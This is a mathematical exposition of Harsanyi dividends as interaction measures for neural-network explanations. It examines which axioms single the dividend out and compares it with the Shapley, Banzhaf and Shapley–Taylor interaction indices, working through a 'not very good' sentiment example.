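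In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal conclude that if one of three players doesn't change the interaction between the other two by being present, then neither does any other player in the trio. They also caution that a zero interaction among all three excludes only a simultaneous interaction, so any two of them may still interact.

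A dividend measures an interaction with all other variables masked, so it can differ from the interaction in the intact input. The −6 for "not good" is the interaction of the two words with "very" masked. In the full phrase, which includes "very", their interaction is −5. Ren and colleagues prove that the interaction of S, measured with a set C of other variables kept, is the sum of I(S ∪ L) over all subsets L of C. For "not" and "good" with "very" kept, that is −6 + 1 = −5. With ten input variables, the interaction of a pair in the intact input is a sum of 2⁸ = 256 dividends, only one of which is the pair's own.

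### Computing every dividend at once

The recursive axiom also leads to a fast algorithm, usually called the fast Möbius transform. The algorithm starts with a table of the output v(S) for every set S. For each variable i in turn, it takes the entry for every set that contains i and subtracts the entry for the same set without i. After the last variable, the table holds the dividends.

| Set | Output | After "not" | After "very" | After "good" |
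|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| not | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| very | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| not, very | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| not, good | −3 | −8 | −8 | −6 |
| very, good | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| not, very, good | 0 | −7 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm works because each subtraction is one use of the recursive axiom. Partway through, the entry for a set S is the dividend of the members of S already processed, measured with the remaining members kept. After the first pass, for instance, the entry for "not good" is −8, the effect of "not" with "good" kept. The pass for "good" then subtracts −2, the effect of "not" with "good" masked, and leaves −6.

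Half of the 2ⁿ sets contain any given variable, so each pass takes 2^(n−1) subtractions and the whole computation takes n · 2^(n−1), or 12 in the example. Applying the formula for I(S) to each set separately takes 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ additions and subtractions, because the formula has 2^s terms for a set with s members. For ten variables, that is 5,120 operations with the passes and 58,025 with the formula. For sixteen, it is about 524,000 and 43 million.

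The saving applies only to the arithmetic. The network still has to run once for every set to fill the first column, and for a large network those runs will take far longer than the subtractions.

The matrix that converts outputs to dividends shows the same structure. Grabisch and Labreuche note that it has a fractal pattern, built from a block with the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The top row keeps the entry without the variable unchanged, and the bottom row subtracts it from the entry with the variable. Running the passes with addition instead of subtraction turns the dividends back into the network's outputs.

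### The version by Grabisch and Roubens

The axiom goes back to Grabisch and Roubens, who set out axioms for measuring interaction among players in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999). Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018), in *An interaction index for multichoice games*, restate it. For every set S with at least two members and every j in S,

I(S) in v = I(S∖{j}) in the game with j present − I(S∖{j}) in the game with j absent,

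where S∖{j} is S without j.

Both games on the right have one player fewer than v, because j's participation is fixed. In the game with j absent, a coalition R of the other players earns v(R). In the game with j present, it earns v(R ∪ {j}) − v(j), where Grabisch and Roubens subtract v(j) so that the empty coalition earns 0. A *Technical Note* (2020) on interactions of different orders describes the two situations as j always participating and j never participating. *Derivative of functions over lattices* (2007) points out that coalitions containing j have no payoff in the smaller game.

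Ren and colleagues keep all the original variables and compute the dividend of S in that set. This gives the same dividend as removing a player would, because I(S) uses only outputs for subsets of S and so doesn't depend on whether j is a player. Subtracting v(j) doesn't matter either, since it changes only the dividend of the empty set, and S∖{j} is not empty.

The removal does matter for a measure that averages over contexts. The Shapley value of "good" is 7/3 in the full phrase but 5 in the two-word game without "not", because the average no longer includes contexts with "not". The recursion subtracts this 5 from the Shapley value of "good" when "not" is always present, which is −1/2. Starting from Shapley values, it therefore gives the pair −1/2 − 5 = −5.5, while the dividend is −6. The rule from the start of this section assigns the pair 0, so it does not satisfy the recursion.

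The restatement by Ridaoui and colleagues contains a misprint that could mislead someone who implements it. They define the payoff with j present as v(R ∪ {j}) − v(R) instead of v(R ∪ {j}) − v(j). The payoff without j is then subtracted twice, and "not good" gets a dividend of −10.

Grabisch and Roubens also give a second recursive axiom, which they prove equivalent to the first for measures that satisfy linearity, dummy and symmetry. Under this axiom, the interaction of S is the score of all of S merged into a single player, minus the interactions of all smaller non-empty subsets of S, each measured in a game without the rest of S. For dividends, this is the method of working upwards from small sets. The merged player "not good" scores −3 − 1 = −4, and subtracting the dividends of "not" (−2) and "good" (4) gives −6 again.

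Fujimoto and colleagues criticize the recursive axiom as "rather technical" and "tailor-made", and replace it with conditions on groups of players who have an effect only when all of them are present. Their criticism also applies to the dividend. Once I(∅) = v(∅) is given, the recursion is enough to compute every dividend, so satisfying it is close to following the formula. Ren and colleagues also define I(S | i kept) by the dividend's own formula. Testing a different measure against the axiom therefore requires reinterpreting that term as the measure's result for a network in which i is always present.

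The recursive axiom gives a reason to use Harsanyi dividends to measure interactions. If an interaction should mean the change that one variable causes in another's effect while all other variables are masked, the recursion expresses exactly that.

### The interaction distribution axiom

The last axiom concerns interaction functions, which are unanimity games with a payoff of c instead of 1. The interaction function for a set T is

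u_T(S) = c if S contains every member of T, and u_T(S) = 0 if not.

The axiom requires that I(T) = c and that every other set have a dividend of 0, so it assigns the whole effect to the set whose members produce it together.

There are three cases to prove:

- **S does not contain all of T.** No subset of S contains all of T either, so every output in the formula for I(S) is 0, and so is the dividend.
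- **S equals T.** The only subset of T that contains all of T is T itself. Its output is c and its sign is plus, so I(T) = c.
- **S contains T and at least one more variable.** The subsets with a non-zero output consist of T plus any selection from the other |S| − |T| variables. Each output is c, and the signs add up to (1 − 1)^(|S|−|T|) = 0.

In the first case, the proof by Ren and colleagues covers only sets strictly inside T. It leaves out sets that neither contain T nor lie inside it, such as "not very" when T is "not good". Their argument also works for these sets, because it requires only that some member of T is missing from the set.

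Suppose a model outputs −6 whenever "not" and "good" are both present, as in "not good" and "not very good". The dividend of the pair is −6, and that of the full phrase is −6 − (−6) = 0, so "very" gets no share of an effect it doesn't contribute to. The rule from the start of this section would instead give −3 each to "not" and "good", from which a reader could wrongly conclude that "good" lowers the output when it appears alone.

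Ren, Zhou and colleagues use a picture of a bird whose forehead, eyes and beak together make up its head. If a network responded only to the complete head, the interaction distribution axiom would assign the whole effect to the three parts together and nothing to the eyes and beak as a pair. A network may also respond to that pair. This response is a separate interaction with its own dividend, and masking the forehead doesn't remove it.

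The name of the interaction distribution axiom comes from Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal (2020), but their version requires less. They introduced the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which reports interactions only for sets of up to k variables, with k chosen by the researcher. Their axiom requires a value of 0 only for sets that lie strictly inside T and have fewer than k members. It doesn't specify the value for T itself or for sets with exactly k members.

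An index with a limit of k needs this latitude because it has to assign the effects of interactions among more than k variables to smaller sets. Suppose that k = 2 and a model outputs 3 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Ren and colleagues' formula for the Shapley–Taylor index in terms of dividends gives each of the three pairs 1 and each single word 0. A second model adds 1 for every pair of those words that is present, with no extra effect when all three are. It gets exactly the same scores, even though it outputs 1 when only two of the words are present and the first model outputs 0. Under the stronger axiom, the first model has a single dividend of 3 and the second has three dividends of 1.

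### The dividends of an OR

An interaction function is an AND. Requiring every AND to have a single non-zero dividend means that the explanation describes all other behaviour in terms of ANDs. A network that does something different but equally simple can therefore get a complicated explanation.

Consider an OR, which outputs c when at least one member of T is present and 0 when none is. Every non-empty subset S of T then has the dividend

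I(S) = (−1)^(|S|+1) c,

and all other dividends are 0.

For the proof, we write the OR as the constant c minus a function g that equals c when all of T is masked and 0 otherwise. If S is a non-empty subset of T, g is non-zero only on the empty subset of S, so the dividend of g for S is (−1)^|S| c. The constant has a dividend of 0 for every non-empty set, so the dividend of the OR for S is −(−1)^|S| c. For the empty set, the dividend is c − c = 0. A variable outside T never changes the output, so every set that contains one has a dividend of 0. Fujimoto and colleagues list the same alternating signs for the case in which T includes all the players.

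Suppose a network outputs 6 if a review contains one or more of the words "good", "great" and "nice", and 0 otherwise. Each word then has a dividend of 6, each pair has −6, and all three together have 6. The total is 18 − 18 + 6 = 6, as efficiency requires. This one-line rule produces seven interactions of equal size. With ten such words there would be 1,023, none small enough to drop.

The signs are also hard to interpret. The negative dividends of the pairs can still be read as redundancy, but the three words together have a *positive* dividend, although the third word is as redundant as the second. The recursive axiom explains why. With "nice" masked, "good" and "great" have an interaction of −6, because whichever comes second adds nothing. With "nice" kept, neither adds anything, so their interaction is 0. The dividend of the three words is therefore 0 − (−6) = 6, which is positive because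 the redundancy between "good" and "great" disappears when "nice" is kept.

The preference for AND comes from measuring outputs against the fully masked input. One could equally start from the intact input and record how the output changes as words are masked. An OR is then simple to describe, because the output falls by c only when every word in T is masked. If outputs are indexed by the masked words, the OR has one non-zero dividend besides the empty set's, while the AND has non-zero dividends of alternating sign for all the subsets of T. Zhang's group later dealt with the asymmetry by adding a separate type of interaction for ORs.

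## Which of the axioms single out the Harsanyi dividend?

A group of axioms singles out the Harsanyi dividend if no other measure satisfies all of them. Ren and colleagues prove that the dividend satisfies each of their seven axioms, but the only uniqueness proof in their paper concerns reconstruction, which isn't one of the seven.

### Five axioms that allow a rule without interactions

Efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry and anonymity don't single out the dividend, because the no-interaction rule from the previous section also satisfies all five. That rule assigns v(∅) to the empty set, the Shapley value to each single variable and 0 to every larger set. Gevaert and Saeys describe any list of single-player scores as an interaction index of order one.

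Efficiency holds because the marginal contributions in any one order add up to v(N) − v(∅). The Shapley values average these contributions over orders, so they have the same total, and adding the v(∅) assigned to the empty set gives v(N). Linearity holds because every number the rule assigns is v(∅), 0 or an average of differences between outputs.

The rule satisfies the dummy axiom because it gives 0 to every set that contains a dummy variable and at least one other variable. It also gives the dummy variable itself the correct score, d, since the average of a constant contribution d is d.

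Symmetry depends only on the single scores, because all larger sets get 0. If i and j are interchangeable, the contribution of i in any order of adding the variables equals the contribution of j in the same order with i and j swapped, so the two averages are equal. Anonymity holds because relabelling the variables changes neither the size of a set nor the collection of orders in the average.

Of the seven axioms, the rule fails only the recursive and interaction distribution axioms. Infinitely many other rules also satisfy the remaining five. For any number λ, even a negative one, adding λ times each dividend to (1 − λ) times the corresponding number from the no-interaction rule gives a rule that satisfies them. The last column of the table uses λ = −1.

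| Set | Dividend | No-interaction rule | Mixture with λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| not | −2 | −14/3 | −22/3 |
| very | 0 | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| good | 4 | 7/3 | 2/3 |
| not, very | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not, good | −6 | 0 | 6 |
| very, good | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| not, very, good | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Sum** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

So a researcher who accepted any measure that met the five axioms could report that "not" and "good" work against each other, don't interact, or reinforce each other.

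Linearity, dummy, anonymity and efficiency do single out the Shapley value. Gevaert and Saeys give the proof, which starts from unanimity games. Consider the game that outputs 1 when "not" and "good" are both present and 0 otherwise. "Very" never changes the output, so its score is 0 by dummy. The other two words are interchangeable, so their scores are equal by anonymity, and efficiency makes each score 1/2. Linearity extends the result to every game.

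The argument fails when the pair also gets its own number. Let b be that number, and let a be the number that "not" and "good" each get. Even if the empty set and "very" get 0, efficiency requires only that 2a + b = 1. The dividend has a = 0 and b = 1, the no-interaction rule has a = 1/2 and b = 0, and the mixture has a = 1 and b = −1.

Ren and colleagues nevertheless cite efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry to explain why they don't simply fit an explanation's numbers to the network's outputs. They argue that fitted numbers aren't reliable from the perspective of game theory, whereas these four axioms ensure that the dividend is trustworthy. But the no-interaction rule also satisfies all four, so they don't single out the dividend.

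### Reconstruction on every masked input

Reconstruction does single out the dividend. Suppose that some numbers J(S) satisfy

Σ J(T) = v(S), summed over all subsets T of S,

for every S. The proof that J(S) = I(S) is by induction on the size of S. For the empty set, the equation reads J(∅) = v(∅), which is I(∅). Now suppose that J and I agree on every set smaller than S. Then

J(S) = v(S) − Σ J(T) = v(S) − Σ I(T) = I(S),

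where both sums run over the subsets of S other than S itself. The last step uses the fact that the dividends also satisfy reconstruction. Ren and colleagues use the same induction, but they write the smaller dividends out in terms of outputs and count signs again.

This proof needs only one table of outputs. If someone gives us eight numbers for "not very good", we can check whether they satisfy all eight reconstruction equations, and if they do, they are the dividends. We can't check linearity or anonymity on a single explanation, because they relate the numbers for one table to the numbers for another.

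All 2ⁿ equations are necessary. Suppose we ignore the real output for "not good", which is −3, and use 3 instead. The pair's dividend becomes 0, the full phrase's becomes −5, and the others stay the same. These dividends still reproduce the other seven outputs exactly, including the one for the full phrase, but they show no interaction between "not" and "good". A test on only a sample of the masked inputs can therefore miss the most important interaction.

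Reconstruction assumes that each number is added to the output when all of its words are present, and the dividends are unique only among explanations of that form. Ren and colleagues call their And-Or graph "the unique faithful explanation", but the theorem covers only the dividends from which the graph is built. The graph groups variables that occur together in several interactions into shared nodes. The same dividends usually allow several groupings, and Ren and colleagues choose one with a greedy search for a short description.

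### Linearity with interaction distribution

Linearity and interaction distribution together also single out the dividend. The proof uses reconstruction to write the whole table as a sum of interaction functions. Let u_T be the interaction function for T with constant c = I(T). For any input S, u_T(S) is I(T) if S contains T and 0 otherwise, so adding up u_T(S) over all T gives v(S).

Let J be any rule that satisfies the two axioms. By linearity, J(S) for the whole table is the sum of its values for the separate functions u_T. By interaction distribution, the function u_S contributes I(S) and every other function contributes 0. So J(S) = I(S).

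For "not very good", the formula for the outputs splits into six terms, such as −6x₁x₃. The interaction distribution axiom assigns each term's coefficient to the set of words in that term, and by linearity, adding these results gives the values for the whole formula.

The proof needs linearity only for sums, because the interaction distribution axiom covers every constant c. If that axiom covered only unanimity games, where c = 1, the proof would also need linearity for multiplication by constants. The sum must include a term for the empty set, whose interaction function is constant. For games with v(∅) = 0, the unanimity games for non-empty sets are enough, and Gevaert and Saeys call them a basis.

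Neither axiom alone singles out the Harsanyi dividend. The no-interaction rule is linear but differs from the dividend. Another rule satisfies interaction distribution by giving the correct dividends for interaction functions, but it assigns 0 to every set for all other tables.

### The recursion and its starting value

The recursive axiom singles out the dividend once we add the condition that the empty set's number is v(∅). Let J be a rule that satisfies this condition for every table of outputs, along with

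J(S ∪ {i}) = J(S | i kept) − J(S),

where J(S | i kept) is the rule's number for S when every input contains i. Suppose that J gives the dividend for every set of size s in every table. Then both terms on the right are dividends, and their difference is I(S ∪ {i}), because the dividend satisfies the same recursion. Since the claim holds for the empty set by assumption, it holds for sets of every size. The induction has to cover all tables at once, because keeping i in every input creates a new table.

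The proof fails without the starting value. Suppose a rule assigns v(N) to the empty set and 0 to every other set. Keeping variable i doesn't change the output on the intact input, so the recursion gives v(N) − v(N) = 0 for each single variable, and 0 − 0 = 0 for larger sets. The rule also satisfies efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry and anonymity. Six of the seven axioms therefore allow an explanation that assigns no effect to any word or combination of words.

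This counterexample depends on taking the recursive axiom's formula literally. Ren and colleagues describe the subtracted term in words as the effect "in the absence of i". Calculating that term with i masked makes the rule fail the axiom, because masking a word usually changes the output. The two readings agree for the dividend.

Grabisch and Roubens apply their recursion only to sets with at least two members, so the scores of single players serve as its starting values. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that these scores determine the scores of all larger sets. Starting from Shapley values gives the Shapley interaction index, starting from Banzhaf values gives the Banzhaf interaction index, and starting from v(i) − v(∅), the change in output when only variable i is unmasked, gives the Harsanyi dividend.

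### Overlap among the seven axioms

Since linearity and interaction distribution single out the dividend, any rule that satisfies them also satisfies efficiency, dummy, symmetry, anonymity and the recursion. The seven axioms are therefore more than are needed to characterise it. The recursion with its starting value also implies the other six axioms, and so does reconstruction, which includes efficiency as one of its 2ⁿ equations.

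Linearity and interaction distribution together determine the Harsanyi dividend, and the other axioms follow from them, so the seven axioms aren't seven independent reasons to trust it. Someone who rejects interaction distribution can keep the first five axioms and use a very different measure. Listing the consequences is still useful, because a reader may want to know that an explanation adds up to the output without caring how the proof works.

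### Characterisations in game theory

Fujimoto and colleagues prove, without using the recursive axiom, that the dividend is the only index that satisfies a set of six properties. They call it the *internal interaction index*. Their games have v(∅) = 0, and their indices assign numbers only to non-empty sets.

- Additivity: the index of a sum of two games is the sum of their indices.
- Monotonicity: if adding players never lowers the payoff, no single player has a negative number.
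- k-monotonicity, for every k ≥ 2: if interactions among two to k players are never negative in any context, no set of two to k players has a negative number.
- Dummy partnership: a partnership is a non-empty group P whose members change nothing until all of them are present. If P always adds v(P) to a coalition of outsiders, its number is v(P), and any set that joins P to outsiders has the number 0.
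- Symmetry: relabelling the players doesn't change the numbers. This is the property that Ren and colleagues call anonymity.
- Internal interaction: the number for S stays the same if one removes all players outside S from the game.

The no-interaction rule fails the dummy partnership axiom. If an output of c requires both "not" and "good", the two words are a dummy partnership and the pair should get c, but the rule gives it 0. The Shapley value, viewed as an index of order one, also fails this axiom, although it satisfies the ordinary dummy axiom. It is therefore a counterexample to Gevaert and Saeys's remark that a single-player value viewed this way satisfies the dummy partnership axiom if and only if it satisfies the ordinary one.

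Additivity, dummy partnership and internal interaction are enough to single out the Harsanyi dividend, without the other three properties. Consider the interaction function for T with the constant c. The members of T form a dummy partnership, so T gets c and every larger set that contains T gets 0. If S lacks a member of T, internal interaction lets us remove all players outside S without changing what S gets. Every coalition in the remaining game earns 0. Adding this game to itself leaves it unchanged, so S gets 0 by additivity. The index therefore satisfies interaction distribution for every non-empty T, and additivity completes the proof as before.

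Fujimoto and colleagues include the other properties to characterise a whole family of indices. The first five properties on their list describe all indices that average the interaction of S over contexts, with non-negative weights that add up to 1 and depend only on the sizes of the sets. Adding internal interaction selects the index that puts all the weight on the context with no other players. Requiring the index to measure each interaction with all other players present would instead select a different index from the family, which gives "not good" −5 instead of −6. Fujimoto and colleagues note that a similar axiom could select any other fixed context. Within this family, the decision to measure interactions against the fully masked input therefore singles out the dividend.

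Billot and Thisse's *How to share when context matters* characterises Möbius values, which differ from the Harsanyi dividend despite the similar name. A Möbius value gives each single player a score by dividing every set's dividend among the set's members, in shares specified by a sharing system. The axioms are efficiency, additivity and null player, which gives 0 to a player who never changes the payoff.

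Many scores satisfy these three axioms. For example, we can share each dividend equally among the words in its set, which gives the Shapley values, or give it entirely to the last word, which gives −2 for "not", 0 for "very" and 1 for "good". Either way, the scores add up to −1. The theorem is therefore about ways of distributing dividends and doesn't single out the dividend as a measure of interaction.

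*Comment on "How to share when context matters"* (Dehez, 2026) reports shortcomings and errors in that article. For linear rules, however, the connection between the three axioms and sharing is easy to verify. In the unanimity game for T, players outside T are null and get 0, so by efficiency the payoffs to the members of T sum to 1. These payoffs are the members' shares, and some may be negative. By linearity, the same shares apply to the dividend of T in every other game.

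### A change of coordinates

Reconstruction means that moving from outputs to dividends is a change of coordinates. The 2ⁿ outputs and the 2ⁿ dividends describe the same function, and each set determines the other. Marichal and Mathonet (2007), in *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index*, state this in terms of polynomials: every function of n zeros and ones can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of distinct variables, with the dividends as the coefficients.

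The conversion therefore loses no information, but this isn't special to the dividend. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens show in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* that the full table can also be recovered from the Shapley interactions for all sets, or from the Banzhaf interactions for all sets. Fujimoto and colleagues extend this to every index in their family, for games with v(∅) = 0. The dividend differs from the other indices in that one gets each output back by simply adding the dividends for all subsets of the words present.

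Uniqueness also explains some of the experimental results that Ren and colleagues offer as evidence of faithfulness. They test their method on functions such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, where each variable is 0 or 1, and count the three products as the true interactions. On these functions, the largest dividends match the true interactions perfectly, with an overlap score of 1.00, while the Shapley interaction index scores 0.61. But the dividends are by definition the coefficients of such a sum, so any program that computes them correctly will recover the true interactions.

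They also add up the numbers for all subsets of an input to predict the network's output, and measure the average squared error. For a five-layer network trained on census data, the error is about 10⁻¹¹ for the dividends and 55.6 for Shapley values. The theorem guarantees an error of 0, apart from rounding, for the dividends of any network and a positive error for any other numbers, so the result confirms only that the program works.

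The dividends do rule out some accounts of how a network computes. A network that scored each word separately and added the scores would have no dividends of order two or more, so the dividend of −6 for "not good" rules out that method. But a program that stored the eight outputs for "not very good" and looked up the right one would have the same dividends as a network that detected the negation. Ren and colleagues write that their graph "encodes the same logic" as the network, but their theorem shows only that the graph and the network give the same outputs on masked versions of one input.

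Other coordinates can suggest a different logic for the same table. Instead of ANDs, we can write the outputs as a sum of ORs, where each number enters the output if at least one of its words is present:

| Set | Number in the sum of ANDs | Number in the sum of ORs |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ (always added) | 1 | 1 |
| not | −2 | −7 |
| very | 0 | 3 |
| good | 4 | 1 |
| not, very | 0 | −1 |
| not, good | −6 | 5 |
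| very, good | 2 | −3 |
| not, very, good | 1 | 1 |

The OR column reproduces all eight of the network's outputs. For "good" alone, it gives 1 + 1 + 5 − 3 + 1 = 5. The numbers in this column are also unique. Linearity and an axiom that gave every OR a single non-zero number, apart from the constant, would together single out these numbers, by the same proof as for interaction distribution. We can't tell from the eight outputs whether the network itself uses ANDs, ORs or neither.

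The dividends also don't determine the network's output when inputs are between masked and unmasked. Marichal and Mathonet describe a second function with the same coefficients, which replaces each product of variables with the smallest variable in it. The two functions agree whenever every variable is 0 or 1. But suppose we mask "very" and set "not" and "good" halfway between their baseline and original values, so that x₁ = x₃ = 1/2. The sum of products gives 1 − 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while the sum of minimums gives 1 − 1 + 2 − 3 = −1. A network could output either value, or a different one, with the same dividends.

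## Which axioms do other interaction measures keep or give up?

The Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf interaction index, the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap are interaction measures that keep most of the dividend's axioms. Each gives up at least one axiom to gain something else, such as an explanation short enough to read. All four are weighted sums of Harsanyi dividends and differ only in the weights. The Shapley value is also a weighted sum of dividends, and its weights are the simplest.

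### Equal shares

The Shapley value gives each member of a set an equal share of that set's dividend:

φ(i) = Σ I(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

To prove this, we add the variables one at a time in some order. When we add i, the output changes by the sum of the dividends of all the sets that i completes, meaning the sets that contain i and otherwise only variables already present. In the order "not", "good", "very", the word "good" completes {good} and {not, good}, so its contribution is 4 − 6 = −2. The last member of T to be added completes T. Each member is last in 1/|T| of the orders, so averaging over all orders gives each of them I(T)/|T|.

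For "not", the formula gives −2 + 0/2 − 6/2 + 1/3 = −14/3, the same as the average over the six orders. The dividend of −6 for "not good" lowers the scores of both words by 3 each.

### The role of context

The interaction between "not" and "good" is −6 with "very" masked, which is their dividend, and −5 with "very" kept. The external interaction index measures every interaction with all the other variables kept. *Decomposition of interaction indices* identifies it with the co-Möbius transform, the name that some papers use. In terms of dividends, it is

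E(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all sets T that contain S.

The external index describes what happens close to the actual input. For a single word, it is how much the output drops when we mask that word in the full phrase. "Very" has an external index of 0 − (−3) = 3 and a dividend of 0, so the external index is more useful for understanding what "very" does in "not very good". The numbers in the previous section's sum of ORs were also external indices, but with the opposite sign for sets of even size.

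We can also mix the two contexts. Suppose we keep each variable outside S with probability x, independently of the others. A dividend I(T) then contributes to the interaction of S only if we happen to keep all |T| − |S| members of T that lie outside S, so the expected interaction is

Σ x^(|T|−|S|) I(T), summed over all sets T that contain S.

For "not" and "good" this is −6 + x. Setting x = 0 gives the dividend, and setting x = 1 gives the external index. The Banzhaf interaction index uses x = 1/2, so each of the other variables has an even chance of being present. The Shapley interaction index averages over all values of x between 0 and 1, which gives I(T) the weight 1/(|T| − |S| + 1). Fujimoto and colleagues characterise a whole family of indices, and Marichal and Mathonet describe each one as an average over x with its own probability distribution.

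| Set | Dividend (x = 0) | External (x = 1) | Banzhaf interaction (x = 1/2) | Shapley interaction (average over x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −2 | −7 | −4.75 | −14/3 |
| very | 0 | 3 | 1.25 | 4/3 |
| good | 4 | 1 | 2.25 | 7/3 |
| not, very | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not, good | −6 | −5 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| very, good | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| not, very, good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **−1** | **−3** | **−2.75** | **−2.5** |

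The last set has the same number in every column because there are no variables outside it to keep or mask. The last two columns agree on pairs only because the phrase has three words. In a longer phrase, the dividend of a four-word set adds a third of its value to the score of each pair inside it under the Shapley interaction index, and a quarter under the Banzhaf interaction index.

### The Shapley interaction index

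The Shapley interaction index comes from decision analysis. According to Ridaoui and colleagues, Murofushi and Soneda proposed an interaction index for pairs of criteria in 1993, and Grabisch extended it to larger sets in 1997. It was meant to describe how a model combines scores on several criteria into one. A positive interaction means the model behaves somewhat like a minimum, so an option must do well on every criterion in the set. A negative interaction means it behaves more like a maximum, so doing well on one criterion is enough.

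Grabisch and Roubens single out the index with linearity, dummy, symmetry, the recursive axiom and the requirement that the scores of single players add up to the total payoff. In terms of dividends, the index is

Σ I(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1), summed over all sets T that contain S.

We can also get these weights from random orders. We fuse the members of S into one player, add the players one at a time, and measure the interaction of S given the players added before it. The dividend of T counts if the fused player is added after all |T| − |S| other members of T, which happens in 1/(|T| − |S| + 1) of the orders. In the example, "very" is added before the fused "not good" in half of the orders, so the interaction is halfway between −6 and −5.

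Starting the recursion from Shapley values gave the same number, −5.5, in an earlier section. The same calculation works for "very" and "good". If "very" is always present, "good" adds 6 without "not" and 1 with it, so its Shapley value is 3.5. If "very" is always masked, "good" adds 4 without "not" and −2 with it, so its Shapley value is 1. The difference is 2.5, as in the table.

The recursive axiom alone doesn't select the dividend, because the interactions use whatever contexts the single scores use. All four measures in the table satisfy the axiom in the form that Grabisch and Roubens use.

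However, the Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency for sets. Its values for all non-empty sets add up to −2.5, while the output changes by −1 from the fully masked phrase to the intact one. The totals differ because the index counts most dividends more than once. It assigns the full dividend of a pair to the pair and half to each member, so that dividend counts twice. The dividend of the full phrase counts 1 + 3/2 + 1 = 3.5 times. The single dividends add up to 2, the pair dividends add up to −4, and the triple's dividend is 1, so the total is 2 + 2 × (−4) + 3.5 × 1 = −2.5.

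This is a defect only if the numbers are supposed to divide up the output. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, point out that the Shapley values already add up to the whole change in output, so the interactions of larger sets would have to sum to zero to preserve efficiency. Grabisch and Roubens require only that the single scores add up to the change in output, and these add up to −1.

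*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives examples in which the double counting gets worse as the number of variables grows. If a model outputs 1 only when all n variables are present, each pair has a Shapley interaction of 1/(n − 1), and the interactions of all pairs add up to n/2. With ten variables the total is 5, although the output never exceeds 1.

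Their second example is a majority vote with three voters, where the output is 1 if at least two are present and 0 otherwise. Every pair has a Shapley interaction of 0, which seems odd because no voter can produce an output of 1 alone. A pair's interaction is 1 when the third voter is absent, because both are needed, and −1 when the third voter is present, because either one is enough. The Shapley interaction averages these two values, so it hides the interaction in each context.

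Dhamdhere and colleagues also call the Shapley interaction index's value of −2 for all three voters non-intuitive. But this value is the change in a pair's interaction, from 1 to −1, when the third voter joins. The Harsanyi dividend is also −2, so anyone who rejects the index because of this number has to reject the dividend too.

### The Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf interaction index is

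Σ I(T)/2^(|T|−|S|), summed over all sets T that contain S.

The Banzhaf interaction index gives each single word its Banzhaf value. It satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and the recursive axiom, but not efficiency. In the example, the scores for single words add up to −1.25 instead of −1.

*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) argues that explanations of models need a different property, generalized 2-efficiency. If two variables are merged into one, the merged variable's interaction with any set of other variables should equal the sum of the two original variables' interactions with that set. In the paper's example, a program splits a review into words before the model processes it. One program might treat "isn't" as one unit and another might split it into "is" and "n't", and the scores of the two parts should add up to the score of the whole.

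In the running example, merging "not" and "very" gives a variable whose interaction with "good" is 0 + 1 − 5 + 1 = −3. The Banzhaf interactions of the separate words with "good" are −5.5 and 2.5, which also add up to −3. Their dividends with "good" are −6 and 2, which add up to −4 instead of −3 because neither pair includes the dividend of the full phrase. The Shapley value, which scores single variables, isn't additive under merging either, since the merged variable has a value of −3.5 but the values of "not" and "very" add up to −10/3.

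The axiom covers only sets that include the merged variable, so Patel and colleagues overstate the benefit when they write that merging should have no effect on how the features' behaviour is explained. For example, merging "not" and "very" changes the Banzhaf value of "good" from 2.25 to 2.5, because it removes the contexts in which only one of the two words is present.

They prove that the Banzhaf interaction index is the only measure that satisfies generalized 2-efficiency, symmetry under relabelling, a limit condition and monotonicity. The limit condition requires the measure to give the full set its dividend. Monotonicity applies to any two games. If the interaction of S is at least as large in the first game as in the second in every context, and larger in some context, the measure must give S a larger number in the first game. If the interaction is the same in every context, the two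 numbers must be equal.

The dividend violates monotonicity because it uses only one context. Consider a model that outputs c when three variables are all present and 0 otherwise. Any two of them have a dividend of 0, whatever the value of c. Patel and colleagues consider this undesirable, since the two variables interact when the third is present. They report a Banzhaf interaction of c for the pair, but their formula gives c/2, the average of 0 and c. A defender of the dividend can reply that the effect is still counted, because the set of all three variables has a dividend of c. The disagreement is about whether a pair's number should include effects that also require other variables.

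The Banzhaf interaction index can also be justified without axioms. Marichal and Mathonet trace this justification to Hammer and Holzman, who looked for the polynomial of limited degree that best fits a full table of outputs, weighting the squared error equally for each input. The Banzhaf interaction of a set of s variables is the coefficient of their product in the best fit of degree s.

### The Shapley–Taylor index

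Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted interaction scores for sets of up to k variables that add up to the change in output. Negation was one of their main examples. They argue that if a network handles sentiment properly, a word such as "not" should interact with the word it modifies, and that a network without this interaction needs fixing.

For sets with fewer than k members, the Shapley–Taylor index is the dividend. For sets with exactly k members, it is

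Σ I(T)/C(|T|, k), summed over all sets T that contain S,

where C(|T|, k) is the number of subsets of T with k members. Every dividend of order k or higher is therefore shared equally among those subsets. With k = 1 this is the equal-shares formula for the Shapley value. With k = 2, the words in the example keep their dividends of −2, 0 and 4, and each pair gets its own dividend plus a third of the dividend of the full phrase. The pairs "not very", "not good" and "very good" get 1/3, −17/3 and 7/3. All six numbers add up to −1.

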